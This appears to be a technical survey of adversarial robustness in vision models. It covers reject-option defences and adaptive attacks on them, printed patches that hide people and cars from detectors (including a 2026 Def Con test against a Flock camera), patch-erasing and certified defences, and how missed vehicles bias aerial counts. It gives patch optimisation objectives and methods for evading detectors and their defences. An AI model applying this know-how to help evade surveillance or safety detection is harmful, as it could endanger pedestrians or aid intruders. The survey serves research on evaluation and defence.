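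They also expected less harm to clean accuracy, and proved it for a very simple case. Suppose all cats look identical, all dogs look identical, the two pictures are exactly ε apart, and 30% of the images are cats. An attacker can turn either picture into the other, so adversarial training trains the network to give both answers for both pictures. The network does best by always answering "dog", which misclassifies the 30% that are cats. With faded labels, a dog that the attacker has turned into the cat picture counts equally towards both classes. The clean cats then make "cat" the best answer for that picture, and the network gets both pictures right.

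### How well it carried over

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1% on correctly classified images. All figures are percentages. Except in the last row, they are error rates among accepted images, under the most successful of several attacks on each image.

| Test | Adversarial training | TRADES | Faded labels | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 18.3 | 13.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
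| L∞ 0.03, as in training | 59.9 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 94.1 |
| L∞ 0.06 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 92.4 | 95.3 |
| L2 2 | 98.3 | 70.9 | 52.2 | 90.6 |
| L1 24 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 58.8 | 97.6 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 79.6 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| Share of attacked noise images accepted | 72.5 | 76.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

Faded labels helped against the L2 and L1 attacks, where the error rate was roughly 40 points lower than with ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, they gave no benefit against L∞ attacks, the kind used in training, and doubling the L∞ budget defeated the method almost completely. The results were better on SVHN, where error rates were 39.1% at the training budget and 53.1% at twice that budget, compared with 48.3% and 87.1% for adversarial training.

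The SVHN figures were already open to doubt. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 starting points in total. The best single run caused a 23.6% error rate, and all the runs together caused 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues took the wider gap as evidence that their network was harder to attack. But it could also mean that individual attacks were getting stuck, perhaps because nearly uniform probabilities give them little gradient to follow, and that a better attack would find more errors.

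Chen and colleagues later built one. Their attack takes each wrong class in turn, pushes its probability as high as possible and keeps the best result. They retrained the defence and counted the share of images on which it gave no accepted wrong answer and labelled the clean version correctly:

| Data and budget | Stutz and colleagues' main attack | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
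| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |

On CIFAR-10 this mostly confirms the results of the full set of seven attacks. On SVHN it overturns the claim that the defence carries over to larger L∞ changes. The original error rate there was 53.1%, which implied that almost half of the answers were right. The two groups counted rejections differently, but Chen and colleagues allowed a higher false positive rate, about 5%, which should have helped the defence. They tested only L∞ attacks, so the L2 and L1 results still rest on the original evaluation.

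### Making the wrong classes equally unlikely

Pang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, kept Feinman and colleagues' density score as the detector and changed the training to make the score harder to fool. Their loss, reverse cross-entropy, uses a reversed label R. For a dog among ten classes, R is 0 for "dog" and 1/9 for each of the others:

L = − Σ Rᵢ · log F(x)ᵢ

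The network learns to give the correct class the lowest probability in F(x), the list of class probabilities, and to spread the rest evenly among the other classes. After training, the software reverses the sign of every logit, so that the lowest becomes the highest. For example, with three classes, an image of a dog might get logits of −4 for "dog" and 1 for each of the others. Reversing the signs gives 4, −1 and −1, which correspond to a probability of 0.987 for "dog" and 0.007 for each of the other two classes.

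Spreading probability evenly across the wrong classes matters more than the reversal. An ordinary network may rate a dog as 9% likely to be a cat and 0.1% likely to be a truck, and these probabilities vary from one dog to the next. If the network rates all the wrong classes as equally unlikely, the features of normal dogs lie close to a thin surface. An adversarial image must then land near the surface of its target class to get a normal density score, which should require a larger and more precise change. The method barely changed accuracy on clean images, with an error rate of 7.02% on CIFAR-10 compared with 7.13% for the same network trained normally.

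To test the defence, Pang and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's attack on the density score, which penalises an adversarial image for looking less normal than the median training image. The average change is in levels out of 255 per pixel value:

| Data and training | Average change needed | Adversarial images that still scored below the median |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 17.1 | 1% |
| MNIST, reverse cross-entropy | 31.6 | 77% |
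| CIFAR-10, normal | 1.3 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | 3.9 | 12% |

Reverse cross-entropy roughly tripled the change needed on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues describe the resulting noise as visible, which is plausible for MNIST. But the 3.9-level change on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the change of about five levels that fooled the dropout detector in 2017, which Carlini and Wagner considered invisible. The last column also overstates how much a working detector would catch. A threshold at the median would reject half of all normal images, and a threshold that rejected only 5% of them would let through some of the remaining 12%.

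The designers obtained these results themselves with one adaptive attack. They also tried attacks based on the reversed loss, which were less effective because that loss is not directly connected to the density score.

### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Faded labels also teach the network to reject images of dogs that it could easily have classified, because the target confidence is down to 0.64 at 5% of the perturbation budget. The method's original score doesn't show this side effect. With tiny changes to the images, an attacker could make this defence reject 99.3% of the MNIST test set.

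Chen and colleagues proposed a score that accounts for such rejections, which they call stratified rejection. A wrong answer always costs 1. Rejecting an image costs less the more someone has changed it, for example

cost of rejection = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

where r is the size of the change and t sets how fast the cost falls. With t = 2 and a budget of 8/255, rejecting a clean image costs 1, rejecting one changed by 2/255 costs 0.56, and rejecting one changed by 4/255 costs 0.25. At the full 8/255, rejection is free. For each image, the attacker chooses whichever alteration costs the system most, and the score is the average cost over all images.

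Their neighbourhood check rejects an image if a PGD search finds a different label nearby. It works with any classifier and isn't trained for a particular cost formula. On CIFAR-10 with t = 2, the average cost was 0.438 for this check on a TRADES network, 0.503 for a confidence threshold on the same network, and 0.984 for faded labels. Under a stricter rule that assigns the full cost to rejecting changes of up to 0.4/255, the average cost for faded labels was 1.000. For every test image, the attacker could either get a wrong answer accepted or force a rejection by changing each colour value by less than half a level.

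The adaptive test of the neighbourhood check needed two kinds of attack. One searched for an image with a confident wrong label that would survive the check, and the other searched for a small change that would trigger a rejection. Chen and colleagues used BPDA because the check is a search with no usable gradient. The full set of attacks reduced robust accuracy with detection to 57.1%, compared with 61.5% under AutoAttack alone.

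On MNIST, an adversarially trained network had 84.7% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 and none at 0.4. With the check, it had 90.4% at 0.4. The check searches within 0.1 of the image, so an adversarial image must lie at least 0.1 past the boundary to pass the check. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 must therefore reach the boundary within 0.3, where the network was already fairly robust. The check adds 20 forward and backward passes to every prediction on MNIST, and ten on CIFAR-10.

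### Unfamiliar images and altered familiar ones

A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 may receive a photograph of a chair, which belongs to none of its ten classes. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes novelty rejection, for inputs very unlike the training data, from ambiguity rejection, for inputs on which a mistake is likely. Novelty rejection is the best possible outcome for the chair because none of the labels is right. An adversarially altered image of a dog, however, still has a correct label. Rejecting it is safer than classifying it as a cat, but a more robust classifier could have labeled it correctly.

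Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, addresses the first problem. The developer adds a large collection of unrelated images to the training and teaches the network to give them uniform probabilities:

loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x_out), uniform)

Here x is a normal training image, x_out is an unrelated one, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. If the network gives a chair a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the nine other classes, the second loss is 4.15. It falls to its minimum of 2.30 when all ten probabilities are 0.1. The hope is that the network will also be unsure about kinds of images that the collection didn't include.

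Ordinary outlier exposure lowers confidence on the chair as it is, but an attacker can alter the chair until the network confidently labels it a cat. The adversarial versions therefore train on the worst case:

loss = L(f(x), y) + λ · max L(f(x_out + δ), uniform) over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf used this approach in 2019 with noise images instead of photographs. In 2020, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein replaced the attack with interval bounds, which gave a proven upper limit on the network's confidence around an outlier. ALOE, also from 2020, attacks both the normal images and the outliers during training.

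A defense that protects against altered photographs may still fail on unfamiliar images, and vice versa. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, the unfamiliar images were random noise that an attack had altered to raise the network's confidence. Ordinary adversarial training gave some protection against altered photographs but accepted 72.5% of the attacked noise. The Mahalanobis detector accepted only 2.4% of the noise but had a 94.1% error rate on altered photographs, even though the attacks on it targeted only the classifier. For the LID detector, the figures were 0.1% and 99.0%.

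Faded labels are the main example of robust training helping with outlier detection. The network never saw noise images in training, but it rejected all of them. But noise is an easy kind of outlier to detect. A wolf looks much like a dog, so an attacker would probably find it easier to raise the network's confidence in "dog" for a photograph of a wolf than for random pixels.

### Later methods

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier from November 2026 is trained to predict the correct class of an altered image instead of lowering its confidence. After training on L∞ attacks, it missed nearly all L2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Faded labels were meant to solve this problem, although this test used a larger L2 budget (3.0 instead of 2).

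Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, asked whether better adversarial training also improves rejection. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with six existing methods under the same conditions and ranked each network's answers from most to least certain. Their main measure, AUGRC, is based on how many wrong answers a system accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. More robust networks weren't reliably better at rejecting their own mistakes. One recent method raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90%, but its AUGRC worsened from 7.85 to 8.00. With the risk of error limited to 5% under AutoAttack, the best of three strong methods could answer only 26% of the images.

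The paper's own method has the network produce an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 18, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, while no evidence gives one third each. The training attack looks for the alteration that changes the evidence most, and the loss penalises that change. The method therefore tries to keep the network as sure about an altered image of a dog as about the original, which is the opposite of the approach taken with faded labels. It improved AUGRC to 6.52, compared with 7.68 for the best existing trade-off, and raised average accuracy from 70.29% to 71.84%.

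Both figures can improve just because the classifier got better, even if its rejection did not. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that language models trained to abstain did better mostly because their answers were better, and notes that Feng and colleagues reported a similar effect for classifiers in 2023. This explains part of the advantage of faded labels on clean images, where the network's error rate before any rejection was 10.1%, compared with 19.4% for adversarial training. Some of Sournac and colleagues' gain does seem to come from rejection, however. With basic data augmentation, their network was slightly less accurate under AutoAttack than the best existing one (55.38% compared with 56.18%) but still had a better AUGRC under attack (10.70 compared with 11.27).

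These comparisons used PGD and AutoAttack, which are designed to change the label. Unlike Chen and colleagues' attack, they aren't designed to make the wrong answer look certain, so the figures may overstate how well the rejection works against an attacker who knows about it.

### Comparing scores

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a classifier with a reject option by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its accuracy on those answers. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall, so a single score combining them depends on how rejections are counted.

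Suppose an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted for 300 of 1,000 images. The system rejects every version of another 100, including the clean one, and the remaining 600 are safe. Stutz and colleagues leave out images that the system never accepts, so their error rate is 300/900, or 33.3%. Tramèr counts rejecting a clean image as an error, which gives 400/1,000, or 40%. The system's robust accuracy is therefore 66.7% by the first measure and 60% by the second.

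The false positive rate also needs care. Chen and colleagues set their thresholds to reject about 5% of the clean images that each network classified correctly. The systems rejected mistakes more often, so the share of all clean images they rejected was usually higher:

| CIFAR-10 system | Clean images rejected | Accuracy on accepted clean images | Robust accuracy with detection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
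| Adversarial training, no rejection | 0% | 84.8% | 47.6% |
| Adversarial training with confidence threshold | 13.0% | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| Extra "abstain" class, trained with PGD | 2.1% | 88.1% | 46.7% |
| Faded labels | 9.1% | 93.2% | 27.7% |
| TRADES, no rejection | 0% | 82.1% | 48.7% |
| TRADES with neighbourhood check | 9.6% | 86.3% | 57.1% |

Faded labels appear to work best on clean images and worst under attack. The neighbourhood check raises the score of TRADES by 8.4 points if rejecting an altered image does not count as an error. If every rejection counts as an error, the score is at most 45.9%, below the 48.7% of the same network without the check. Whether the check is an improvement therefore depends on how serious a rejection is for the user.

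Two scores are comparable if they use the same data, distance, budget and rule for counting rejections, if the systems reject clean images at similar rates, and if the attack on each system also targeted its rejection rule. A classifier that never rejects is easier to compare, because its robust accuracy is the same whether or not rejecting an altered image counts as an error. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network, with 73.71% at 8/255, is therefore ahead of every system in the table even though it must classify every image. It is also far larger than those networks, and a neighbourhood check might raise its score too.

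## People and cars hidden from camera software

An object detector that misses a person or a car leaves them off its list of detections, whereas a classifier with a reject option at least records that it rejected an image.

### How a detector makes its list

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes how YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time, finds objects. The network reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each direction and predicts five boxes in every grid cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a probability for each class. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify them.

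The software then shortens the list in two steps:

1. It gives each candidate a confidence, here the objectness score times the class probability, and drops every candidate below a threshold.
2. It removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes any others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the candidates that are left.

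The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and one is ten pixels to the right of the other, they share 27,000 pixels and cover 33,000, so their overlap is 0.82.

Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.4, the overlap limit is 0.5, and the camera sees one person standing next to a litter bin. A and B are the two boxes just described, and C surrounds the bin. The table shows each candidate's confidence that it contains a person:

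| Candidate | No attack | Attack lowers A only | Attack lowers A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B: the same person, slightly to the right | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| C: the bin | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Output | one person (A) | one person (B) | empty list |

Without an attack, the software removes C because of the threshold and B as a duplicate of A. Lowering A's score alone doesn't hide the person, because B is then no longer removed as a duplicate. Xu, Wang and Lu (*Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, 2026) therefore count a person as hidden only if no "person" box in the final output overlaps the person's true position by at least 0.5.

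Most candidates cover background, so the threshold removes hundreds of them from every normal image. Once A and B fall below the threshold, the software discards them as it does the bin, and does not count this as an error.

### A printed square that hid people

Early physical attacks on detectors targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People are harder to hide because their clothes, poses and sizes vary. In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a square pattern, about 40 centimetres wide, that could hide a person who held it in front of their body. They had full access to the YOLOv2 detector and searched for one pattern that would lower its scores on photographs of many different people.

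They made three versions, which lowered different scores, and tested them by adding them digitally to a separate set of photographs. The confidence threshold was 0.4. As a control, they also tested a square of random noise:

| Pattern placed on each person | Share of people still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Lowers the probability of "person" | 77.58% |
| Lowers that probability times objectness | 39.31% |
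| Lowers objectness | 26.46% |

The first figure is 100% by definition, because Thys and colleagues used the detector's own results on the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. Based on the control, covering part of the body accounts for about 13 points of the drop, and the pattern itself accounts for the other 61. Patterns designed to lower only the probability of "person" worked poorly and tended to make the detector report another class. One came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one.

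A printed copy also worked in front of a real camera, but Thys and colleagues reported no success rate for it. The person had to hold it in the right place, and it didn't transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Hiding someone from a video is harder than hiding them in one photograph because the detector has a chance to find them in every frame. If each frame independently had a 26% chance of revealing the person, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames would be only about 5%. The real chance is probably higher because successive frames are similar.

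### The Toyota at Def Con

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity executive, runs noRecognition, a project that designs patterns to stop camera software from recognising people and objects. In August 2026, he and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of these patterns. They drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras log passing vehicles and their number plates. According to TechSpot, this was the project's first public test and took place at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch.

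Donut Media's video shows a more mixed result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera's software identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. The camera still detected the car when the pattern covered its body, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera stopped triggering only after the team also covered the windows. Bitdefender mentions that the wheels were a problem too.

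The test therefore showed that one camera could miss a car with its body and windows covered. It didn't show how reliably this works or how much of the effect came from the pattern. Carscoops doesn't give the number of passes or quote a response from Flock. Covering the windows with plain material might also lower the software's confidence, since windows help make a car recognizable. A run with a plain wrap over the same surfaces would have tested this, as the square of random noise did in 2019.

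The accounts also differ on what the camera keeps. Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the Yaris correctly but the software logged nothing, and TechSpot also says the pattern doesn't stop a camera from recording. But Swearingen told Donut Media that the camera doesn't save a photo when its confidence that a car is present is below 75%. Both could be true if the camera films continuously and saves photos separately. A police officer searching the saved records would then not find the car, even though a person watching the video would notice it at once.

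Several of the project's larger claims are supported only by Swearingen's own statements. Cybercrime Magazine (2026) attributes to him both the figure of 31 million tests and the claim that he can now produce working patterns on demand. A large number of tests indicates a long search, but it does not show how well the resulting patterns work on a camera that was not used in that search.

The project also tests its patterns against 11 models. hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of the research, lists five that detect people, four that detect faces and two that recognise whose face it is. None of them detects vehicles or number plates, so these results are little evidence of whether a pattern would hide a car from a Flock camera. One of the person detectors is not open-source and came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera. In simulations, clothing patterns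 hid the wearer from that detector in 148 of 240 tests (61.7%). According to the summary, the project compares its patterns with solid black clothing of the same size, a kind of control that the car test lacked.

Independent tests would help, but noRecognition keeps its strongest patterns off its website, which makes them harder for outsiders to check. Withholding the patterns stops camera operators from training their models on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. Swearingen also has a commercial interest in the results. A crowdfunding campaign for the clothing had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*.

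About a day before the Def Con test, Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) warned that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing. Even a pattern that passes might stop working when the software changes. The wearer couldn't tell, because a camera doesn't show whether it has detected someone.

### Privacy and safety

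The main argument for these patterns is that people can't opt out of being watched. Police departments across the United States use Flock's camera network. Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) reports that the cameras can also track cars without plates, so hiding a plate wouldn't keep a driver out of the network. Another argument is the risk of mistakes. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes an account of police wanting an alert even when only some characters of a plate match. Officers are supposed to compare the plates themselves, and one who doesn't could stop the wrong driver.

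Similar concerns led Simon Weckert to design a camouflage shirt in Berlin, where police had installed object-recognition cameras near the Kottbusser Tor subway stop. Many such cameras can flag people who are loitering or lying on the ground. Weckert told 404 Media that they could single out homeless people.

The patterns could endanger the people who wear them, because a shirt that hides someone from a street camera might also hide them from an approaching car. Xu and colleagues point out that missing even one pedestrian can be catastrophic. The 2019 pattern transferred poorly, which suggests that this won't always happen, but the wearer can't tell which cars will miss them. Intruders could also use the patterns to get past security cameras. The wrap on the Yaris created a more immediate danger because it covered the windows and blocked the driver's view.

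A car that combines several kinds of sensor is less vulnerable, because a printed pattern designed to fool a camera may not affect the other sensors. RAND, a research organisation, recommends combining sensors for this reason in its work on military systems.

### Finding and erasing the pattern

Many defences look for the part of the image that contains the patch, erase it, and then run the object detector on the rest. This is outlier detection applied to parts of an image, and the system repairs the image instead of rejecting it.

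In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (August 2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared nine such defences and two certified ones under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, which they applied to a total of 94,000 images. Their main measure was average precision (AP), which combines the share of people found with the share of reported boxes that are correct, across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100.

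The table gives the AP for people under attacks meant to hide them. The last column is the lowest result for any detector and attack:

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Model of what normal images look like | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Large general-purpose segmentation model | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Detector trained to find patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
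| LGS | Abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Adyolo | Detector trained to find patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Segmentation network trained on patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense detail | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activity inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.2 | 12.0 |

All nine defences helped on average, but their lowest results show that how well they work depends heavily on the patch and the detector. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, while PAD took about 30 seconds, which is far too slow for live video. PAD also did worse with printed patches than with digital ones, because it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them, hiding them from the detector.

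Patches that looked like natural pictures were the hardest for the defences to find. Against one such type, SAC made no difference and DIFFender lowered the AP by six points. But these patches also hid fewer people in the first place. The undefended detectors had an AP of 73.5 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three types that looked less natural.

Training on more varied patches helped even against patterns that the training didn't include. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their collection, its AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3 on one unfamiliar type of patch and from 34.3 to 64.5 on a T-shirt pattern. This weakens noRecognition's case for secrecy, since an operator may be able to defend against patterns without seeing them. But retraining helped Adyolo much less on the first type, raising its AP only from 18.3 to 22.4.

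The results in the table come from patches that targeted only the object detector. Zheng and colleagues also designed attacks against the defences themselves, which got past most of them. SAC was easy to evade, while PAD held up well. They attribute PAD's result to a complex model that makes gradients hard to use, and DIFFender's partial resistance to its randomness. Both are typical causes of masked gradients, so a better attack might still succeed. Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more encouraging, because an attacker who avoids the dense detail or strong activity that these defences look for also makes the patch less effective.

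For erasing the patch to work, enough of the object must also remain visible. Erasing a square on someone's chest leaves the head and legs visible, but erasing a wrap that covers a whole car would erase the car. Zheng and colleagues left defending against patterns printed on clothes and cars for future work.

### Certificates against hidden objects

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, proposed the first general defence with a mathematical guarantee against hiding patches. It runs an ordinary object detector alongside a second model that estimates, for each part of the image, whether any object is there. The system then compares the two:

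- If the second model finds an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.
- If the detector draws a box where the second model finds nothing, the system accepts the box.
- If the two agree, it also uses the detector's boxes.

The guarantee depends on a second model that a small patch can't control. This model examines the image through many small windows, so a patch affects only those that it touches. If the patch is p pixels wide, each window is r pixels wide and neighbouring windows are s pixels apart, the number of affected windows in each direction is at most

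⌈ (p + r − 1) / s ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A patch 32 pixels wide, with windows 33 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, affects at most 64/8 = 8 windows in each direction. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has 48 in each direction, so the patch affects at most 64 of 2,304 windows, or less than 3%. The model then combines the windows in a way that limits the influence of any few of them, for example by majority vote. In many ordinary networks, each feature depends on a large part of the image, so the same patch could affect most of them.

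Classifiers built on this principle can lose more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet. DetectorGuard avoids most of that loss because it keeps the ordinary detector's boxes when the second model misses an object. Its performance on clean images was within 1% of the ordinary detector's.

DetectorGuard guarantees that an attacker using a single patch of limited size can't silently hide an object that passes a mathematical check. Wherever the attacker places the patch within the stated limits, the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Objects that fail the check have no guarantee. An alert doesn't identify the hidden object, so someone still has to look at the image.

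ObjectSeeker, from 2023, runs the detector on many copies of the image with different parts covered, so that some copies show the object without the patch. It then combines the results. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches, because the method has to try every combination of patch locations.

They also tested both certified defences against one strong type of patch. On YOLOv3, a later version of YOLOv2, AP was 32.2 without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 69.2 with ObjectSeeker. NutNet, which offers no guarantee, reached 87.4. AP also depends on the quality of the boxes, so a correct alert from DetectorGuard may not raise its score.

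### Detectors that resist small changes

Adversarial training works for object detectors much as it does for classifiers, but the developer has to choose which kind of mistake to train against. An attack can make a detector miss an object, report one that isn't there, put an object's box in the wrong place or give the object the wrong label. Training against one of these mistakes may give less protection against the others.

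Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, instead limit how strongly the network can react to any change in the image. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

The constants of successive layers multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change could together make it 1,024 times larger. A stack of layers with a constant of 1 can't make it larger. LipSSD rebuilds SSD, a standard one-stage detector, mostly from layers with a constant of 1, but leaves the part that predicts the position and size of the boxes unrestricted.

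In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues tested it against attacks that make objects vanish by changing pixels anywhere in the image. A second version, SLipSSD, allows a larger constant in exchange for better performance on clean images. The table gives the AP, averaged over classes, before and after the attack:

| Images and L2 budget | Ordinary SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Pascal VOC), 3 | 78.7 → 2.2 | 65.1 → 19.5 | 56.6 → 37.4 |
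| Street scenes (KITTI), 1 | 79.8 → 32.7 | 80.0 → 76.3 | 76.8 → 75.9 |
| Airport runways (LARD), 1 | 95.1 → 16.0 | 95.4 → 24.4 | 94.8 → 47.7 |

The street-scene results are the most impressive, because SLipSSD lost almost nothing on either clean or attacked images, but the attack budget was tiny. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, moves each colour value by about a seventh of one level out of 255. On everyday objects, LipSSD gained robustness but lost 22 points on clean images. An attack on its classification loss reduced its AP to 16.6, so the 37.4 in the table isn't the worst case for that budget.

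The defence can also be combined with adversarial training. With everyday objects and a budget of 5, the vanishing attack reduced ordinary SSD to an AP of 0.9. Adversarial training raised the AP to 33.1, and SLipSSD with adversarial training reached 34.7. Lébé and colleagues emphasise gains of up to 15 points from the combination, but the largest gain was against attacks that change labels. Against vanishing attacks the gain was only 1.6 points, and AP on clean images fell by about 3 points.

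These tests don't cover printed patterns, which change the image far more than these budgets allow. LipSSD doesn't provide certificates, because it is hard to prove how a small change to the image affects the boxes and the removal of duplicates. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary SSD but runs just as fast.

### Checking the output for contradictions

*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for signs of an attack in the detector's own output. The detector gives each class a code of ones and zeros and predicts each digit separately, whereas an ordinary detector has one output for each class. These are Hadamard codes, so any two differ in exactly half their digits, and a small error doesn't turn one class into another.

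Suppose the code is 1100 for "car", 1010 for "person" and 1001 for "background". The network's output for a clean picture of a car is 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1. Decoding this gives 0.85 for "car" and 0.05 for each of the others. These add up to 0.95, so they need a correction of only 0.05 to become valid probabilities. If an attack raises the last two digits to 0.9, the output no longer resembles any of the three codes. Decoding then gives 0.05 for every class, and the correction rises to 0.85. A large correction suggests that someone has tampered with the image.

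The best version compares the size of the correction with what is normal for an object detected with that confidence. Görnhardt and colleagues tested it in June 2026 on Faster R-CNN. They compared it with feature squeezing, an older method that checks whether the predictions change when the image is simplified and takes three times as much computation:

| Attack | Hadamard code, AUROC | Feature squeezing, AUROC |
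|---|---|---|
| Inventing objects | 94.7% | 82.1% |
| Changing labels | 93.8% | 80.9% |
| Making objects vanish | 70.6% | 83.5% |
| All attacks and random noise together | 74.4% | 69.8% |

The method has the better overall result and barely affects performance on clean images, but it is much weaker against vanishing attacks than against the other attacks. This may be because it averages the corrections over the objects in the output, and a hidden object may leave nothing to measure. Feature squeezing can still detect the attack if the object reappears in the simplified copy. The tested attacks targeted only the object detector, so an attacker who also tried to keep the digits consistent might reduce the 70.6% further.

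## Aircraft and vehicles missed in overhead images

Satellites and drones collect far more images than people can examine, so software often searches them first. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual arrangement in drone surveillance, in which an object detector picks out possible aircraft and vehicles and a human operator confirms or rejects each one. The operator can reject a false alarm but never sees an aircraft that the detector missed. Someone who studies traffic or economic activity may see even less, perhaps only a vehicle count or the change since last month. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) notes that every later count, track and alert depends on what the detector finds, and that more data can't make up for what it misses.

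### How missed vehicles bias a count

Suppose an area contains N vehicles. The detector finds a share r of them and also reports f objects that aren't vehicles. On average, the count is

count = r · N + f

Suppose tests on ordinary images have given a detection rate of r = 0.9 and f = 10 false detections per image. A car park with 400 vehicles then produces a count of 370, and an analyst can recover the true number by calculating (370 − 10) / 0.9 = 400. If the owners of 100 of the vehicles put patches on the roofs, and the detection rate for those vehicles falls to 0.3, the new count is 0.9 × 300 + 0.3 × 100 + 10 = 310. The same correction now gives 333, so the analyst reports that 67 vehicles have left when all 400 are still there.

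A car park with 333 ordinary vehicles would also produce a count of 310. The count depends on both N and r, so the analyst can't tell from the count alone which of them has changed. Averaging many images reduces random errors but leaves the shortfall of 67. Percentage changes are more reliable if the same share of vehicles carries patches throughout, since r then stays constant and nearly cancels out.

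### Printed patches on real cars

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first overhead tests with real cars, described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They attacked a YOLOv3 car detector to which they had full access. One design was a printed sheet for the roof, 119 by 84 centimetres. The other used three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, so that a driver could park between them without altering the car.

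They optimised each pattern P on photographs of the place where they planned to use it:

minimise (highest objectness score in the image) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

The non-printability score (NPS) adds up each pixel's distance from the nearest printable colour. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours smooth patterns. During the search, the software randomly varied the pattern's size, angle, brightness and contrast to imitate real conditions.

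Du and colleagues then filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. The table shows the average objectness score of stationary cars with the pattern, as a percentage of their average score without it. Lower figures mean a more effective attack.

| Place and light | Pattern | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
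| Side street, sun | Roof | 25% | 29% | – |
| Side street, shade | Roof | 26% | 20% | – |
| Side street, sun | Strips | 43% | 75% | – |
| Car park, sun | Roof | 51% | 75% | – |
| Car park, shade | Roof | – | – | 21% |

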